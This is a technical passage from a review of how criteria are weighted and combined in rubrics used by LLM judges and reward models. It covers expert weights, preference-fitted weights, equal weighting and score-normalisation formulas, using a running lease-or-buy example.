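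where N is the size of the panel and n is the number of members who call the criterion essential. The ratio is +1 if everyone does, −1 if no one does, and above zero if a majority does. Criteria above zero are the rubric's core criteria.

Ordering calibration is the rank correlation between these ratios and the absolute values of the weights. It is 1 if the weights rank the criteria in the same order as the panel did, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if heavier weights tend to go to less necessary criteria.

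Aich and colleagues could calculate the correlation between the experts' weights and the panel's ratios for only 48 rubrics, because in the other 12 the panel had given every criterion the same ratio. The average correlation was 0.195, so the experts' weights followed the panel's view only loosely. Ten rubrics had negative correlations, meaning they tended to give more credit for what the panel considered less essential.

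The ten negative correlations don't prove that those experts got their weights backwards. The rubrics have about 15 criteria on average, and at that length chance alone typically moves a rank correlation by more than 0.2 in either direction, so some of the ten may be slightly negative by accident. The low average is harder to attribute to chance, but it could reflect the panel's mistakes as well as the experts'. Aich and colleagues repeated some of their other tests with models from other companies, but not the one on weights. A panel of real professionals might agree with the rubrics' weights.

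### How much a failure costs

Putting criteria in the right order doesn't guarantee that an important failure lowers the score enough. Aich and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, one reported measurement and clear headings, but only 1 point for recommending that the freeze hold. A memo with no recommendation would still earn 15 of 16 points. With weights of 5 for the recommendation, 3 for the measurement and 1 for the filename, the same memo would earn 4 of 9.

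Failure score retention turns this into a number. It is the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and does everything else right, taking whichever core criterion is cheapest to fail:

FSR = the largest value, over the core criteria, of 1 − |w| / (P + Q)

Here |w| is the size of the criterion's weight, P is the sum of the positive weights, and Q is the sum of the negative weights without their signs. A high value is bad because a response can then fail at something essential and lose very little.

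We can apply both measures to the van rubric by supposing that a panel of five votes as follows. For a penalty, the panelists vote on whether checking for the fault is essential.

| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear recommendation | +5 | 5 | +1 |
| Cost comparison | +4 | 5 | +1 |
| Correct tax treatment | +3 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Mileage limits | +2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Invented tax rule | −4 | 4 | +0.6 |
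| Unrelated section | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Padding | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The weights and the votes put the criteria in nearly the same order, with an ordering calibration of 0.94. Of the four core criteria, correct tax treatment has the lowest weight, 3. The positive weights add up to 14 and the negative ones to 7 in absolute value, so failure score retention is 1 − 3/21, or 0.86. An answer that didn't explain the tax rules but had no other weakness would keep 86% of the score.

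The formula counts an avoided penalty as credit, so the denominator is 21. The same answer would score 11/14, or 79%, if the denominator included only the points a response can earn.

If the writer swaps the sizes of two weights, giving the recommendation +1 and padding −5, ordering calibration drops to −0.17. Failure score retention rises to 0.95, because an answer that never says whether to lease or buy loses only 1 of 21 points.

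The average failure score retention in the 60 expert rubrics was also 0.95, but the measure rises with the length of the rubric. If a rubric has 26 criteria, about the average for ResearchRubrics, and all of them are core, at least one must have no more than a 26th of the total weight. So retention can't be lower than 0.96, however sensible the weights. The measure is more useful for comparing different weights for the same criteria.

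Aich and colleagues made that comparison by deliberately damaging 35 of the rubrics, moving weight from core criteria to the others without changing any wording. When they aimed to move a quarter of the total weight, average ordering calibration fell from 0.19 to −0.52. Moving more weight barely changed it further, because the order had already flipped. Failure score retention kept rising, from 0.956 before the damage to 0.996 at the highest setting. They also ran 17 other measures of rubric quality, such as whether criteria were relevant or duplicated each other. Sixteen of these did not change, so a rubric can do well on them and still have bad weights.

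This evidence is thin for penalties. Aich and colleagues looked only at the size of each weight and left penalties for later work. They excluded any rubric with a negative weight from the damage experiment.

### Supervisors' weights and supervisors' marks

Even weights that match people's stated priorities may not bring the final scores closer to people's marks. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with university theses. The paper's grading system, RubiSCoT, uses a language model to score each part of a thesis on several criteria, then combines the scores using weights its developers had chosen.

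In one study, 84 thesis supervisors set the weights. For each of five parts of a thesis, such as the introduction or the literature review, a supervisor divided 100% among the criteria, so raising one criterion's weight meant lowering another's. If supervisors had rated each criterion separately, they could have called everything very important.

The supervisors' average weights differed from the developers' by 4.3 percentage points per criterion. The gap was largest for introductions, where the developers gave 16 points more than the supervisors to how the student positions the thesis in its academic field. The supervisors gave more weight to how the student framed the problem and whether the sources were relevant. The two sets of weights nearly matched on research design.

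Gursahaney and colleagues then rescored 80 theses that supervisors had already marked, and measured how far the system's scores were from the human marks.

| Weights | Average deviation from supervisors' marks |
|---|---|
| Developers' original weights | 11.18% |
| One set from all supervisors | 11.16% |
| Separate sets for bachelor's and master's theses | 11.28% |
| Separate sets for technical and non-technical subjects | 11.07% |
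| Separate sets for all four combinations | 10.85% |

The best result was a third of a percentage point better than the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.458). For comparison, two supervisors' marks for the same thesis differed by 4.44% on average.

The supervisors who answered the anonymous survey weren't matched to those who had marked the theses, so the new weights may not reflect the markers' priorities. People may also mark differently from how they say they do. But Gursahaney and colleagues suspect that most of the gap comes from differences in how the system and the supervisors interpret the criteria and judge the evidence.

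They also suggest that scores on individual criteria may have varied too little for weights to matter. If a literature review gets 70, 72 and 74 on three criteria, any set of weights that adds up to 100% will give it a mark between 70 and 74. Weights matter much more when verdicts are yes or no. The two answers about the van get opposite verdicts on five of the seven criteria, and changing the tax penalty by one point can change which answer wins. The survey can't help set that penalty, because supervisors were asked only how to divide up credit, not how many marks a thesis should lose for a false claim.

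## Estimating weights from human preference data

People who can't say how many points an answer should lose for inventing a tax rule can usually say which of two answers they prefer. If raters compare enough pairs of answers, a program can estimate the weights that best explain their choices. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether something is a fault or how serious it is.

### The Bradley-Terry model

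The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. With rubric scores, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ w · (a − b) )

where w is a criterion's weight, a and b are the verdicts on the two answers, and the sum runs over all the criteria. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability: 50% at 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1.

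Suppose the fitted weights are +0.6 for comparing the costs of leasing and buying and −1.2 for an invented tax rule. If one answer has both and another has neither, the weighted difference is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and raters would prefer the first about 35% of the time. An answer with only the comparison would beat the one with neither 65% of the time, and an answer with only the invented rule would beat it 23% of the time. The invented rule has twice the weight of the comparison, so in the van rubric, where the comparison is worth 4 points, the penalty would be 8 points instead of 4, and Answer A's raw sum would fall from 7 to 3.

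Simple counts show where such weights come from. Take 100 pairs in which the answers differ only in the cost comparison. If raters choose the answer that has it 65 times, its weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln(65/35) = 0.62. If they choose the answer with the invented rule in 23 of 100 pairs that differ only in that, its weight is ln(23/77) = −1.21. Real answers differ in several ways at once, so a program searches for the weights that make all the observed choices most likely. It does this by minimising the average, over all pairs, of

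−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

A criterion's weight can be estimated only if the two answers in some pairs get different verdicts on it. When both answers get the same verdict, the criterion adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. This makes weights for rare faults hard to estimate. If only three pairs include an answer with an invented rule, and raters reject that answer each time, the best-fitting penalty is infinite unless the fitting program limits the size of the weights.

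*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other assumptions, which often fail in practice. Preferences must be transitive, a single score must capture them, and choices must not depend on who is rating. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that people often fit the model without knowing whether their data have the structure it needs. A rubric adds the assumption that the effects of its criteria are additive, so an invented rule lowers the score of an excellent answer as much as that of a poor one.

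### NVIDIA's negative weight on verbosity

An early negative weight appears in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models to predict these ratings, one built on Meta's Llama 3 70B and the other on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. They then combined the five predictions into one score.

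| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The paper misprints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3". NVIDIA gives it as 0.3 in the model card for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and recommends the same five weights for producing a single score.

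With the 340B weights, an answer that is one level more correct but two levels wordier scores slightly higher, since it gains 0.74 for correctness and loses 0.66 for verbosity. With the 70B weights, the gain and loss are equal.

Wang and colleagues say only that the weights came from "a search for optimal weights". They describe their weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as the ones that best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one of each, so the search apparently used that benchmark. They also report the models' accuracy on RewardBench, 88.8% for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger. If the search did use RewardBench, these figures make the weights look better than they are, because the weights were tested on the same pairs used to choose them.

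The negative weight for verbosity measures its effect while the other attributes stay fixed, so it doesn't mean that the raters disliked wordy answers. They barely took verbosity into account, as their ratings for verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of +0.06. Complex answers probably tend to be wordy, and complexity has a positive weight, so the penalty may favour the shorter of two answers that are equally complex and correct.

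"Verbosity" here also covers more than padding, since the rating guidelines give a very long answer the top verbosity score whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Raters also had boxes to tick for incorrect information, irrelevant information and repetition, which are close to the three penalties in the van rubric, but the reward models learned only the five overall ratings.

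Wang and colleagues didn't use the verbosity penalty when they trained chatbots. Their training reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, so their experiments can't show how the penalty would affect a policy.

Four months later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) that they could do without the weighted sum. They trained one reward model on all five ratings, which scored 92.4% on RewardBench, and another on helpfulness alone, which scored 93.0%. Training the helpfulness model further on people's choices between answers produced their best model, which gives a single score and reached 94.1%. A policy trained on this model's scores wrote longer answers, averaging 2,200 characters compared with 1,729 before training. It also improved from 38.1% to 57.6% on a test that corrects for length, which Wang and colleagues take as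 a sign that the extra text was meaningful.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

HelpSteer2-Preference required raters to say whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could flag pairs in which both responses were too bad to compare. These grades contain information that separate ratings of each response do not capture. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.

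Wang and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a model to such data. In the table, d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and m is the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). The last column shows the loss, which is the quantity minimized in fitting, when raters call the chosen answer "much better" and d is 2.

| Method | Loss | Value at d = 2, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(d) | 0.13 |
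| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 1.31 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(d) | 0.38 |

The regular loss doesn't depend on the grade and is already close to zero. The margin loss stays high until the gap is well above 3, so the grade determines how far apart the scores should be. If raters called answers "much better" than otherwise identical ones that contained an invented rule, the margin loss would push the penalty for inventing a rule beyond 3. The scaled loss counts the pair three times, which gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a gap of any particular size.

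The model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and the models trained with the other two losses both scored 91.5%. Using the grades therefore helped, but not when "much better" was treated as a fixed distance. Wang and colleagues were training whole reward models, but the same formulas apply when only a rubric's weights are unknown.

Raters agree less about the strength of a preference than these formulas might suggest. When Wang and colleagues had raters grade preference strength, the raw grades scored 0.489 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.878 after they kept only the three closest grades for each pair, then removed pairs where those three grades were still far apart or their average rounded to zero. Weights fitted to the remaining pairs will tend to be too large, because the pairs that divided raters are missing.

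### Fitting weights when every prompt has its own rubric

HelpSteer2's attributes apply to any response, so thousands of pairs can be used to estimate each weight. The van rubric applies to only one prompt, so estimating its seven weights would require many pairs of answers to that prompt, and the results would be useless for the next one. Researchers who want fitted weights for such rubrics need a way to transfer them from one prompt to another.

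Similar tasks can share weights. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online retail, scores responses on several abilities and fits the abilities' weights to people's choices between responses. It compares four kinds of weights by how often the resulting scores agree with choices not used in the fitting.

| Weights | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Equal | 82.6% |
| One fitted set for all tasks | 85.2% |
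| One fitted set per category of task | 87.1% |
| One fitted set per task | 89.0% |

More specific weights did better at every step. The benchmark's final weights, fitted to all the available pairs, match the human preference in 90.4% of those same pairs, and overfitting raises this figure by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Another option is to train a model that predicts weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* trains a small neural network that takes the judge's scores and the type of each criterion and returns a positive weight for each. The network can weight criteria that weren't in its training data. Compared with equal weights, its weights raised accuracy in nine of ten settings and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth. The benchmark's official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten and made no difference in two. The paper's explanation is that a criterion's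 influence is its weight multiplied by how far the responses differ on it, so an important criterion with a large weight can have little influence if most responses meet it.

Lv and colleagues trained a model to write criteria and set their weights together, using 16 experts' choices between research reports. The model received a reward for matching the experts' choices and a smaller one based on a language model's assessment of its rubric. It lost a point for an invalid format.

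On questions kept out of training, the best of these rubrics picked the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general-purpose rubric written by people, which was no better than chance. Most of the gain came from the human choices. Accuracy was still 64.8% when the language model's opinion was left out of training, but fell to 61.5% when the human choices were left out. When Lv and colleagues used the rubrics to train a research agent, its score on a separate benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. Training with GPT-5's rubrics gave a score of 43.4. These results don't separate the effect of better weights from that of better criteria.

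Any two of the experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the rubrics. The true limit may be higher, because they tested the rubrics against the experts' majority vote, which is more reliable than one person's judgment.

### Weights from sources other than human choices

Human comparisons are expensive, so several recent methods try to estimate weights without them and use human preferences only to test the results.

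*Importance comparisons.* The method in *Not All Criteria Matter* has a language model compare the criteria themselves. For every pair of criteria, the model judges which matters more for the prompt. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the comparison counts as a draw if the answers differ. A winning criterion should get a fixed multiple of the loser's weight. Suppose the multiple is 2, and the model ranks the van rubric's recommendation above the cost comparison and both above mileage limits. The comparisons form a table:

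| | Recommendation | Cost comparison | Mileage limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost comparison | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mileage limits | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

No weights fit this table exactly. It gives the recommendation twice the weight of the comparison, and the comparison twice the weight of the mileage limits. The recommendation should therefore have four times the weight of the mileage limits, but the table gives it only twice. The method uses the table's principal eigenvector, a standard compromise, which gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the pairwise comparisons contradict each other too much, the method gives the model its earlier reasons and has it redo all the comparisons.

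The method was more accurate than equal weights on all six benchmarks tested, averaging 75.7% compared with 73.0%. The researchers chose its settings separately for each benchmark, which may overstate its advantage somewhat, although it did well with any multiple of 2 or more. Training raised a small Qwen model's score on a length-corrected test from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the new weights. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of criteria, so a rubric with 26 criteria requires 650 for each prompt.

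*Judge uncertainty.* Pan and colleagues, who give the judge six paraphrases of each criterion, convert its consistency into a weight using a method called conformal calibration:

1. They take about 2,000 verdicts for which the correct answer is known, and measure how far the share of "yes" answers across the paraphrases is from the correct answer, which is 1 or 0.
2. For a new criterion, they take the majority verdict and measure how far the share of "yes" answers is from that.
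3. The raw weight is roughly the proportion of the 2,000 distances that are at least as large as the new one. Dividing each raw weight by their total makes the weights add up to 1.

If all six answers agree, the distance is 0 and the raw weight is 1. If one disagrees, the distance is 1/6. If only 300 of the 2,000 known cases have a distance at least that large, the raw weight is about 0.15. The method guarantees that correct verdicts seldom get very low weights, provided the new cases resemble the 2,000 known ones.

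Average accuracy across three judges and five benchmarks rose from 71.9% with equal weights to 76.7% with the new weights. A Qwen model trained with the new weights won 76.5% of its comparisons on a set of hard prompts, against 61.9% for one trained with equal weights. But a judge's certainty is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. A judge with little tax knowledge may give uncertain verdicts on whether a rule is invented, and the most serious fault in the van rubric would then get one of the smallest weights.

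*Correlated criteria.* If a rubric asks separately for the monthly cost of a lease and the total cost over four years, most answers will give both or neither, and equal weights will nearly double the credit for one piece of work. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reduce the weights of such criteria. They derive an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong response, which falls as the following ratio rises:

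(w · μ)² / (wᵀ Σ w)

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how well each criterion separates good responses from bad, and Σ records how the criteria's errors vary together. Finding the best weights requires human labels to estimate μ. Shen and colleagues avoid this by removing the correlations between criteria, a step called whitening, and then treating all criteria as equally informative. They can estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses. If the two lease criteria had a correlation of 0.8 and every criterion varied equally, each would get a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, compared with 1 for an unrelated criterion. Together they would count for about 1.5 instead of 2.

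Shen and colleagues combined this with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a procedure that splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes duplicates. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 70.0% with RRD's criteria at equal weights. Weights assigned by a language model raised this to 72.4%, and whitened weights to 73.3%. The test had only 350 pairs, so the last gain is about three more correct picks. On a set of 10,200 human choices, the three weightings ranked in the same order, with 71.2% for equal weights, 72.6% for model-assigned weights and 73.7% for whitened weights.

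*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested the whitened weights with different criteria, changing only the weighting, and found no consistent improvement. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how their scores are combined.

### Putting different prompts on one scale

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of 2 on that prompt and 4 on another can't show which answer is better. The spread of scores can also differ between prompts, because raters may be more decisive about some than others.

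Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, correct for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students by their answers to shared questions. Their subject is search results. A language model compares documents found for the same query, which gives each a Bradley-Terry score, and then checks every document against the same five yes-or-no criteria. The easiest is whether the document is on topic, and the hardest is whether it treats the topic in depth. The probability that a document meets a criterion is

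P(met) = σ( γ · (τ · θ + α − β) )

where θ is the document's Bradley-Terry score. The criterion has a difficulty β and a discrimination γ, which measures how sharply it separates better documents from worse ones. Both are the same for every query. Each query has its own τ and α, which stretch and shift its scores until they fit the verdicts on the shared criteria. The order of documents within a query never changes.

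Forty-six people graded 2,268 of the documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after calibration.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI responses. It would require a few criteria that apply to every prompt, such as "Answers the question directly", as well as criteria written for individual prompts. It would help most when researchers average scores across prompts, and less in GRPO training, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

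### When raters prefer the fault

The main objection to fitted weights is that they reproduce the raters' mistakes. Suppose that when two answers about the van differ only in padding, raters choose the padded one 55% of the time because it looks more thorough. The fitted weight is then ln(55/45) = +0.20, so a criterion meant to penalize padding rewards it. An invented tax rule could get an even larger positive weight, because it sounds confident and specific, and a rater who doesn't know tax law may take it for expertise. If 60% of raters preferred the answer that contained it, its weight would be +0.41.

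*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, had people rate verbosity separately so that a model could distinguish length from quality and not favour length for its own sake. With these ratings, a developer can also include length in the fit, then remove or reverse its weight before using the scores. This requires knowing in advance which bias to measure, and confidence is harder to measure than length.

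Better raters and stricter checks may also weaken the length bias. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which used more raters per response and discarded about half of all ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later raters were less influenced by length. But the responses also changed, becoming three times as long on average, so the raters may not account for the whole drop.

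A developer can also fix the signs by hand and estimate only the sizes from the data. This prevents a padding penalty from turning into a reward. But if the raters like padding, the best-fitting weight the constraint allows is zero, and the penalty disappears. The developer then has to choose its size some other way, such as by using the severity scales that experts use.

None of these remedies helps with falsehoods that raters don't notice. HelpSteer2's guidelines let raters say they were unsure when they couldn't verify key information, which at least identifies the doubtful cases. For the tax rule, the choices of people who know tax law would be more useful than any correction to other raters' choices.

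### The case for equal weights

The weights may hardly matter. The classic argument for this is Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared ways of predicting outcomes such as graduate students' grades from several pieces of information. Adding the pieces with equal weights, after putting them on a common scale and giving each the right sign, predicted better than expert judges did. On new cases, equal weights often did about as well as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better.

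Part of the reason is that fitted weights are noisy. In the example of 100 pairs that differ only in the cost comparison, the estimate of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. With 20 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would include zero. Equal weights have no sampling error because they aren't estimated from the data. Also, when the pieces of information tend to rise and fall together, almost any set of positive weights ranks cases in nearly the same order.

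With equal weights, Answer A about the van scores 4 − 3 = 1 and Answer B scores 2, so B still wins. Without the padding criterion, they would tie at 2. Under equal weights, the result depends on how many faults the rubric's writer happened to list, and an invented tax rule lowers the score no more than a section about logos does.

Rubrics with penalties are also a hard case for Dawes's argument. A long answer like A tends to meet more of both the reward and the penalty criteria, so its score relative to a shorter answer depends on how the rubric weights completeness against faults. Dawes's method also needs the correct sign for each criterion, and biased raters may get the signs wrong.

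In most recent comparisons, unequal weights are more accurate than equal weights by a few percentage points. The table gives average accuracy at predicting which response is better. Each row uses different benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Work | Source of the unequal weights | Equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EcomWriteBench* | Human choices, by task | 82.6% | 89.0% |
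| *Not All Criteria Matter* | Comparisons of criteria by a language model | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | Consistency of the judge | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Correlations between criteria | 67.6% | 70.7% |

Assigning weights directly is less reliable. When GPT-4.1 chose a number for each criterion in the tests for *Not All Criteria Matter*, average accuracy was 73.2%, almost the same as with equal weights and lower on two of the six benchmarks. Average accuracy reached 74.5% with weights chosen from a few named levels of importance, as Gunjal and colleagues had their model do. This indirectly supports severity scales, though a language model chose the levels, not human experts. Official weights had mixed results in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, which is consistent with Aich and colleagues' finding that experts' weights only loosely matched the views of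 a simulated panel.

Better criteria usually improve accuracy more than better weights do. RRD's criteria improved GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 14.4 points, and its weights added 3.3. When Pan and colleagues replaced human-checked rubrics with ones written by a language model, one judge's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, and their weighting recovered only 1.3 points.

Almost none of this evidence concerns penalties. *Not All Criteria Matter*, Pan and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all require weights of zero or more, and the network trained for *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* produces only positive weights. Shen and colleagues argue that this restriction loses nothing, because a writer can rewrite any negative criterion as a positive one. That is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show how much weight a rubric should give to avoiding an invented tax rule.

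## Combining rewards and penalties into one score

Answer A about the van has a raw sum of 7 and Answer B has 9, so B is better, but readers can't tell from the sums alone how good either answer is. Nine points would be respectable on a rubric that offers 14 but very low on one that offers 200. Researchers therefore convert the raw sum to a common scale. Answer B scores 0.64, 0.76 or 1.29, depending on the formula.

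All the formulas use four quantities. As before, P is the total of the positive weights, and Q is the total of the negative weights without their signs (14 and 7 for the van). E is the points a response earns on positive criteria, and L is the points it loses to penalties, so its raw sum is E − L. Answer A has E = 14 and L = 7, and Answer B has E = 9 and L = 0.

Two extreme responses show how the formulas behave. An empty answer meets no criteria, so E and L are both 0. An answer with only faults invents the tax rule, discusses logos, repeats itself and says nothing useful, so E = 0 and L = 7.

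### Dividing by the positive total

Sharma and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues both divide the raw sum by the points a response could have earned:

positive-total score = (E − L) / P

Answer A scores 7/14 = 0.50, Answer B scores 9/14 = 0.64, and the empty answer scores 0. A response scores 1 only if it meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalty. A response that scores below 0 did worse than the empty answer. The lowest possible score, −Q/P, differs between rubrics. For the van rubric it is −0.50, which is the faults-only answer's score.

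The formula doesn't work if there are no positive weights to divide by. That can't happen with a whole PRBench rubric, but Akyürek and colleagues also report scores for separate categories of criteria, such as legal accuracy or the handling of uncertainty. In some rubrics, all the criteria in a category are penalties. The researchers use a different formula for these category scores.

### Counting avoided faults as credit

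The alternative, which they call the min-normalised score, measures how far a response is above the worst possible raw sum, −Q:

min-normalised score = (E − L + Q) / (P + Q)

Answer A now scores 14/21 = 0.67, Answer B scores 16/21 = 0.76, and the empty answer scores 7/21 = 0.33. Scores always lie between 0 and 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate their training reward by adding the weights of the positive criteria that the response meets to the sizes of the penalties it avoids, then dividing by the total size of all the weights. This is equivalent to the min-normalised score, because a response that loses L points to penalties avoids penalties worth Q − L and therefore has a reward of (E + Q − L) / (P + Q). Their training data had no negative weights, so Q was always 0 and the reward was E / P.

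The min-normalised score has the advantage of being the same whether the writer words a fault as a penalty or as an avoidance criterion. If the writer replaces "States the false rule", worth −4, with "Does not state the false rule", worth +4, P rises to 18 and Q falls to 3.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-total score, before | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Positive-total score, after | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
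| Min-normalised score, before and after | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The new wording adds 4 to every response's raw sum and subtracts 4 from Q, so the numerator and denominator of the min-normalised fraction stay the same. The formula therefore removes the effect of wording completely, provided the judge's verdicts reverse along with the wording. Akyürek and colleagues say only that their formula reduces sensitivity to wording.

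The disadvantage is that a response gets credit for every fault it doesn't commit, however unlikely. If the van rubric also had a 10-point penalty for recommending tax fraud, Answer A's min-normalised score would rise to 0.77, Answer B's to 0.84 and the empty answer's to 0.55. Their positive-total scores wouldn't change. A long list of improbable faults can therefore give a weak model a fairly high min-normalised score.

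### Dividing by the sum of all weights

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights. This is harmless when every weight is positive. With signed weights, the penalties shrink the denominator:

(E − L) / (P − Q)

For the van rubric, the denominator is 14 − 7 = 7. Answer A scores 1.0, which looks perfect, and Answer B scores 1.29, but a perfect response would score 2.

If the penalties add up to more than the rewards, the scores also change sign. For example, if the penalty for the invented rule were 12 points, Q would be 15 and the denominator would be −1. Answer A's raw sum of −1 would become a score of +1, and Answer B's raw sum of 9 would become −9. Training on these scores would favour the answer with the invented tax rule. If P and Q were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

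It is easy to include negative weights in the denominator by accident. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well research agents revise their reports, using questions and rubrics from ResearchRubrics and two other benchmarks. The scoring formula in the main text divides by the sum of all the weights. An appendix explains that this is a simplification, that the denominator must exclude negative weights, and that the reported results use the corrected formula.

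Gunjal and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every criterion a positive weight. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls have positive wording, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns credit by satisfying them.

The rubrics in the paper's appendix don't fit that description. They give pitfalls a weight of −1, and the wording varies. One is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and another is for a question about where boric acid dissolves better.

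| Pitfall | Meaning of "met" | Effect at −1 | Effect at +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast | The response omits a warning | Penalises the omission | Rewards the omission |
| Must not assume that a constant for ionic compounds determines the solubility of boric acid | The response avoids a mistake | Penalises the correct answer | Rewards the correct answer |

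Neither weight works for both items. The instructions for generating medical rubrics require the first kind of wording: every pitfall must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If one of their examples, "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer", had a weight of +0.9, a response would earn credit for failing to give the right answer. The footnote can therefore be accurate only if someone reworded such items before training. If nobody did, the effect would not be negligible, because the rubrics contain about one pitfall per question.

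### MoReBench's formula

The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* multiplies each weight by its own sign, which makes every negative weight positive and so turns penalties into rewards. If the verdict r is 1 for each criterion a response meets and −1 for each one it doesn't meet, Answer A gets a perfect 1.0, Answer B gets −0.14 and the empty answer gets −1.

That can't be the intended reading, but the appendix on the metric doesn't explain how to code verdicts on penalties, and the judge's prompt asks only whether the reasoning meets the criterion, yes or no. There are two simple repairs, and they give the same result. One is to set r to 1 when a response avoids a penalty. The other is to leave r alone and delete the sign function. Either way, the score becomes

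(2E − 2L + Q − P) / (P + Q) = 2 × (min-normalised score) − 1

Answer A then scores 0.33, Answer B 0.52 and the empty answer −0.33.

According to the text, the worst possible response should get 0 and the best 100, but the repaired formula gives the worst response −1, or −100 on that scale. If r were 1 for each positive criterion met and each penalty avoided, and 0 otherwise, the printed formula would give the min-normalised score, which has the stated range.

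The published scores mean different things depending on whether the scale runs from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. To test the rubrics, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. A score of 0.53 means that the arguments got about 77% of the weight right on the first scale, but 53% on the second. The effect of MoReBench's length correction also depends on where zero is, because the correction multiplies the average score.

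### When the formula makes a difference

The table gives the scores of all four answers.

| Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Empty | Faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-total | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Min-normalised | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0 |
| MoReBench, repaired | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Sum of all weights | 1.00 | 1.29 | 0 | −1.00 |

Every row ranks the responses in the same order. P and Q are the same for all responses to one prompt, so each formula only adds a constant to the raw sum and multiplies the result by another constant. If the multiplier is positive, the order and the relative distances between responses stay the same. This is also true of dividing by the sum of all weights when P is larger than Q.

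GRPO training is also unaffected if it divides by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. In a group of Answer A, Answer B and the empty answer, the raw sums are 7, 9 and 0, with an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 3.86. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.43, 0.95 and −1.38. The result is the same for every row of the table.

The scale does matter in versions of GRPO that skip the division. The gap between Answers A and B is 0.14 on the positive-total score and 0.10 on the min-normalised score. The min-normalised score therefore reduces the influence of prompts whose rubrics have many penalties.

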